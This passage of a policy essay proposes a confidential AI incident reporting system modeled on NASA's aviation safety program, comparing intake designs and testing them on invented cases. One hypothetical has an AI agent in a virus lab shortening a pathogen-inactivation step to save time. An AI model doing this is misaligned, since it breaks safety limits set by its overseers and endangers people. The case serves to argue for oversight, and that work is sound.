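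The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to pass on this kind of warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but asked NASA to run it, having recognised that pilots wouldn't trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The process, set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, goes like this:

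1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends in a report. The sender's name appears only on a strip that NASA can detach.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a crime, it goes to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In both cases the names stay on.
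3. If it describes an urgent hazard, the analysts send an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the sender for more detail. NASA then removes the names and returns the strip as proof that the person reported.
5. Staff keep a broad category for every report, analyse some of them fully for a public database, and destroy the originals.

The FAA also won't fine a pilot or suspend his licence for a violation it learns of from another source if he reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been accidental and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

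NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months and has received over 2.3 million in total. These have led to more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move an "X" marking a closed stretch of pavement, so that pilots wouldn't mistake it for one in use.

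NASA does not verify the reports sent to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to *ASRS Database Online*, and it cannot make anyone fix the problems they describe. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The system's reputation rests on pilots' trust and a long list of fixes, which are decent evidence but much weaker than a controlled comparison.

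The FAA can encourage pilots to report by promising not to take their licences, but AI developers mostly fear lawsuits and lost customers, which no regulator can waive. The closest counterparts to pilots are a developer's engineers, the outside testers who probe its models, and staff at businesses that use those models. Each may know about a failure and have personal reasons to keep quiet. A confidential channel for AI should be designed mainly for these people, and companies should keep their legal duty to report.

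NASA's confidential reporting system offers no protection once a plane has crashed, and that rule is worth copying too. An AI reporting system with the same rule would protect an engineer who reported a close call, but a company couldn't use it to hide a death.

NASA's practice of destroying original reports protects pilots, but it wouldn't suit AI because engineers need the exact inputs and model version to reproduce a software failure. A confidential reporting unit for AI would have to keep the machine logs and delete only the information that identifies people.

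### Who reads it all

NASA can afford to assign two analysts to each report because its system is small. It received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, while the FDA handles 6 million a year, nearly 60 times as many. If two people spent five minutes each on every FDA report, the work would take a million hours a year, or about 600 full-time staff. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main technical body for AI at the time, had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. At $150,000 a person, that would have paid for 67 people.

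People had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

If the extra records had been mostly noise, that share would have fallen. Instead the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. This supports broad intake, since the larger pile held more real dangers. It also supports the people who worry about noise, because security teams now have twice as many harmless flaws to get through on the way to the dangerous ones. (Attackers may also be using AI to exploit more flaws, so the steady share doesn't show that the new records are as good as the old ones.)

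Security teams often find out later whether attackers used a flaw, and they can use those cases to improve how they rank new ones. An AI incident office would lack this advantage, because it may go for decades without learning which reports of AI helping with weapons pointed to a real danger.

An AI office would therefore have to let software do most of the first sorting and reserve its staff for a small share of reports. The main practical argument for separate review is that without it, the same few dozen people would handle both billing disputes and biosecurity failures, and the more numerous reports would tend to take up their time.

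### Choosing between the designs

| | (a) One system | (b) One intake, separate review | (c) Separate systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a report | One form | One form, plus a confidential option | The sender must pick the right system |
| Severe events | Compete with routine harms for reviewers | Own reviewers | Own reviewers |
| Near misses | Public, like everything else | Confidential, with lessons published | Confidential, with lessons published |
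| Links between minor and severe events | Easy to spot | Easy to spot if reviewers share data | Easy to miss |
| Main weakness | People won't report near misses | Sorting mistakes at the start | Gaps and duplicated work |

Design (a) is the cheapest, and staff who see every report might notice connections that specialists would miss. But it has to apply one disclosure rule to very different reports. If all reports are public, engineers will stay silent and the public will learn how to defeat safeguards. If all reports are confidential, nobody outside the agency can check how it handles thousands of ordinary complaints.

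The case for design (c) is stronger than it may seem. People are most likely to trust a promise of confidentiality when those who make it work separately from those who issue fines. Existing agencies also know their fields. The FDA, for example, understands faulty scanners better than a new AI office would. But some harms don't clearly belong to one agency. Someone whose husband died after months of using a companion app may not know which agency to tell, and each agency may think another is responsible. Separate databases would also hide connections between reports. If one model version deletes users' files and also ignores safety limits in a laboratory, the same fault may have caused both.

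Gailmard and colleagues propose a central intake that would pass reports to expert agencies, which has much of the benefit of (c). Design (b) goes a little further by giving near misses their own reviewers, outside any regulator. People would report through a single website with two buttons, and the second would send the report to the independent unit before any regulator saw it.

### Three reports

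The cases below are invented, and so are the times, apart from any legal deadlines. They assume a US version of design (b).

A father asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give his two-year-old, and the chatbot gives three times the correct dose. A pharmacist catches the mistake before the child takes any. The father presses the app's report button, and the app attaches the conversation and the model version with his consent.

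The intake office receives the report at once. Software labels it as wrong medical advice with no injury, puts it in the routine queue and sends a copy to the developer the next morning. Probably nobody in the office opens it that week, but the weekly statistical screening includes it. Suppose the database holds 200,000 reports, 1,000 of them about wrong doses, and this model version has 400 reports. The expected number of wrong-dose reports for the version is then 2. By the third week there are 9, which puts the lower limit of the information component at about 0.8, above the threshold of zero.

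A reviewer then reads all nine reports. If the chatbot legally counts as a medical device, she sends them to the FDA, and otherwise to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Either agency could ask the developer how often this version gets doses wrong, and the developer could correct the errors with an update within days. The public would see the number of reports beside the number of health conversations the version had handled. If the child had been hospitalized, the report would have gone to the severe-event team on the first day.

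This route relies on the developer reporting its error rate honestly and on users noticing errors. Most parents who get a wrong dose don't have a pharmacist with them to catch it.

On Thursday a woman finds messages on her late husband's phone in which the companion app he had used for months encouraged him to kill himself. She fills in the form on the public website. Because she reports a death, a member of the severe-event team reads the form by the end of Friday.

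The team first tells the app's operator and the developer of its underlying model to keep their logs. Both companies may also have to file their own reports by one of the legal deadlines. The team doesn't wait for a pattern of reports, because a chatbot encouraging suicide is on the short list of events that need only one. Within a week, it asks the operator to search for similar conversations and report how many it finds. Depending on the answer, the team could publish a warning, press the operator to block such replies, or refer the case to the FTC or a state attorney general.

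The team may never establish that the app caused this death, but it can establish from the transcript what the app wrote. When the review ends, the office publishes a summary without names. The widow can sue or talk to the press before then, because the confidential route doesn't cover deaths.

All this assumes the team has the legal power to make companies keep and search their logs. Without it, a company could refuse, and the team would have only the messages on one person's phone.

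**A near miss in a laboratory.** An AI agent runs the robots that prepare virus samples at a university. To save time, it shortens the heating step that makes the samples harmless. A technician spots the change in the log before anyone carries the samples out of the secure room. Nobody is hurt, but the technician worries his supervisor will blame him for not checking sooner.

He presses the second button, and his report goes directly to the independent unit. The short list also includes an AI system weakening a safety step that keeps a pathogen contained, so an analyst reads the report the same day and calls him. She removes his name and the university's, keeps the machine log and sends him his proof of reporting. Within two days the unit alerts the agent's developer, other laboratories that use it, and the CDC, which helps regulate work with dangerous pathogens.

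The unit can't order anyone to act, but the developer can stop the agent from changing safety steps, and the other laboratories can check their own samples that afternoon. TWA's pilots needed roughly this kind of warning in 1974. If live samples had already left the room, the unit would have treated the event as an accident and passed the report on with the names attached, as NASA does.

### Untested assumptions

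The design depends most on sorting reports correctly when they arrive. The technician could easily have used the wrong button and written "the robot skipped ten minutes of heating", which looks like a complaint about a faulty appliance. Software that sorts by outcome would find no injury and put the report in the routine queue. An agency could test the sorting before launch by mixing invented reports like this one with real complaints and counting how many of the invented ones reach the right reviewer.

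Reporters may also be much easier to identify than in aviation, where a pilot's report is one of about 10,000 in a month. If only a handful of laboratories use a particular agent, a supervisor who read an alert about a shortened heating step would know which technician had reported it. The unit could withhold details or delay the alert, but then other laboratories would learn too little or learn it too late.

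It isn't clear that enough people would use the confidential route. Most railway companies declined a similar arrangement, and an AI company could discourage its staff from using one without forbidding it. The unit would also need secure funding and a law that barred ministers from seeing its files. Some pilots feared cuts even to the 50-year-old ASRS when NASA asked for public comments on the programme, though officials described the exercise as a routine review.
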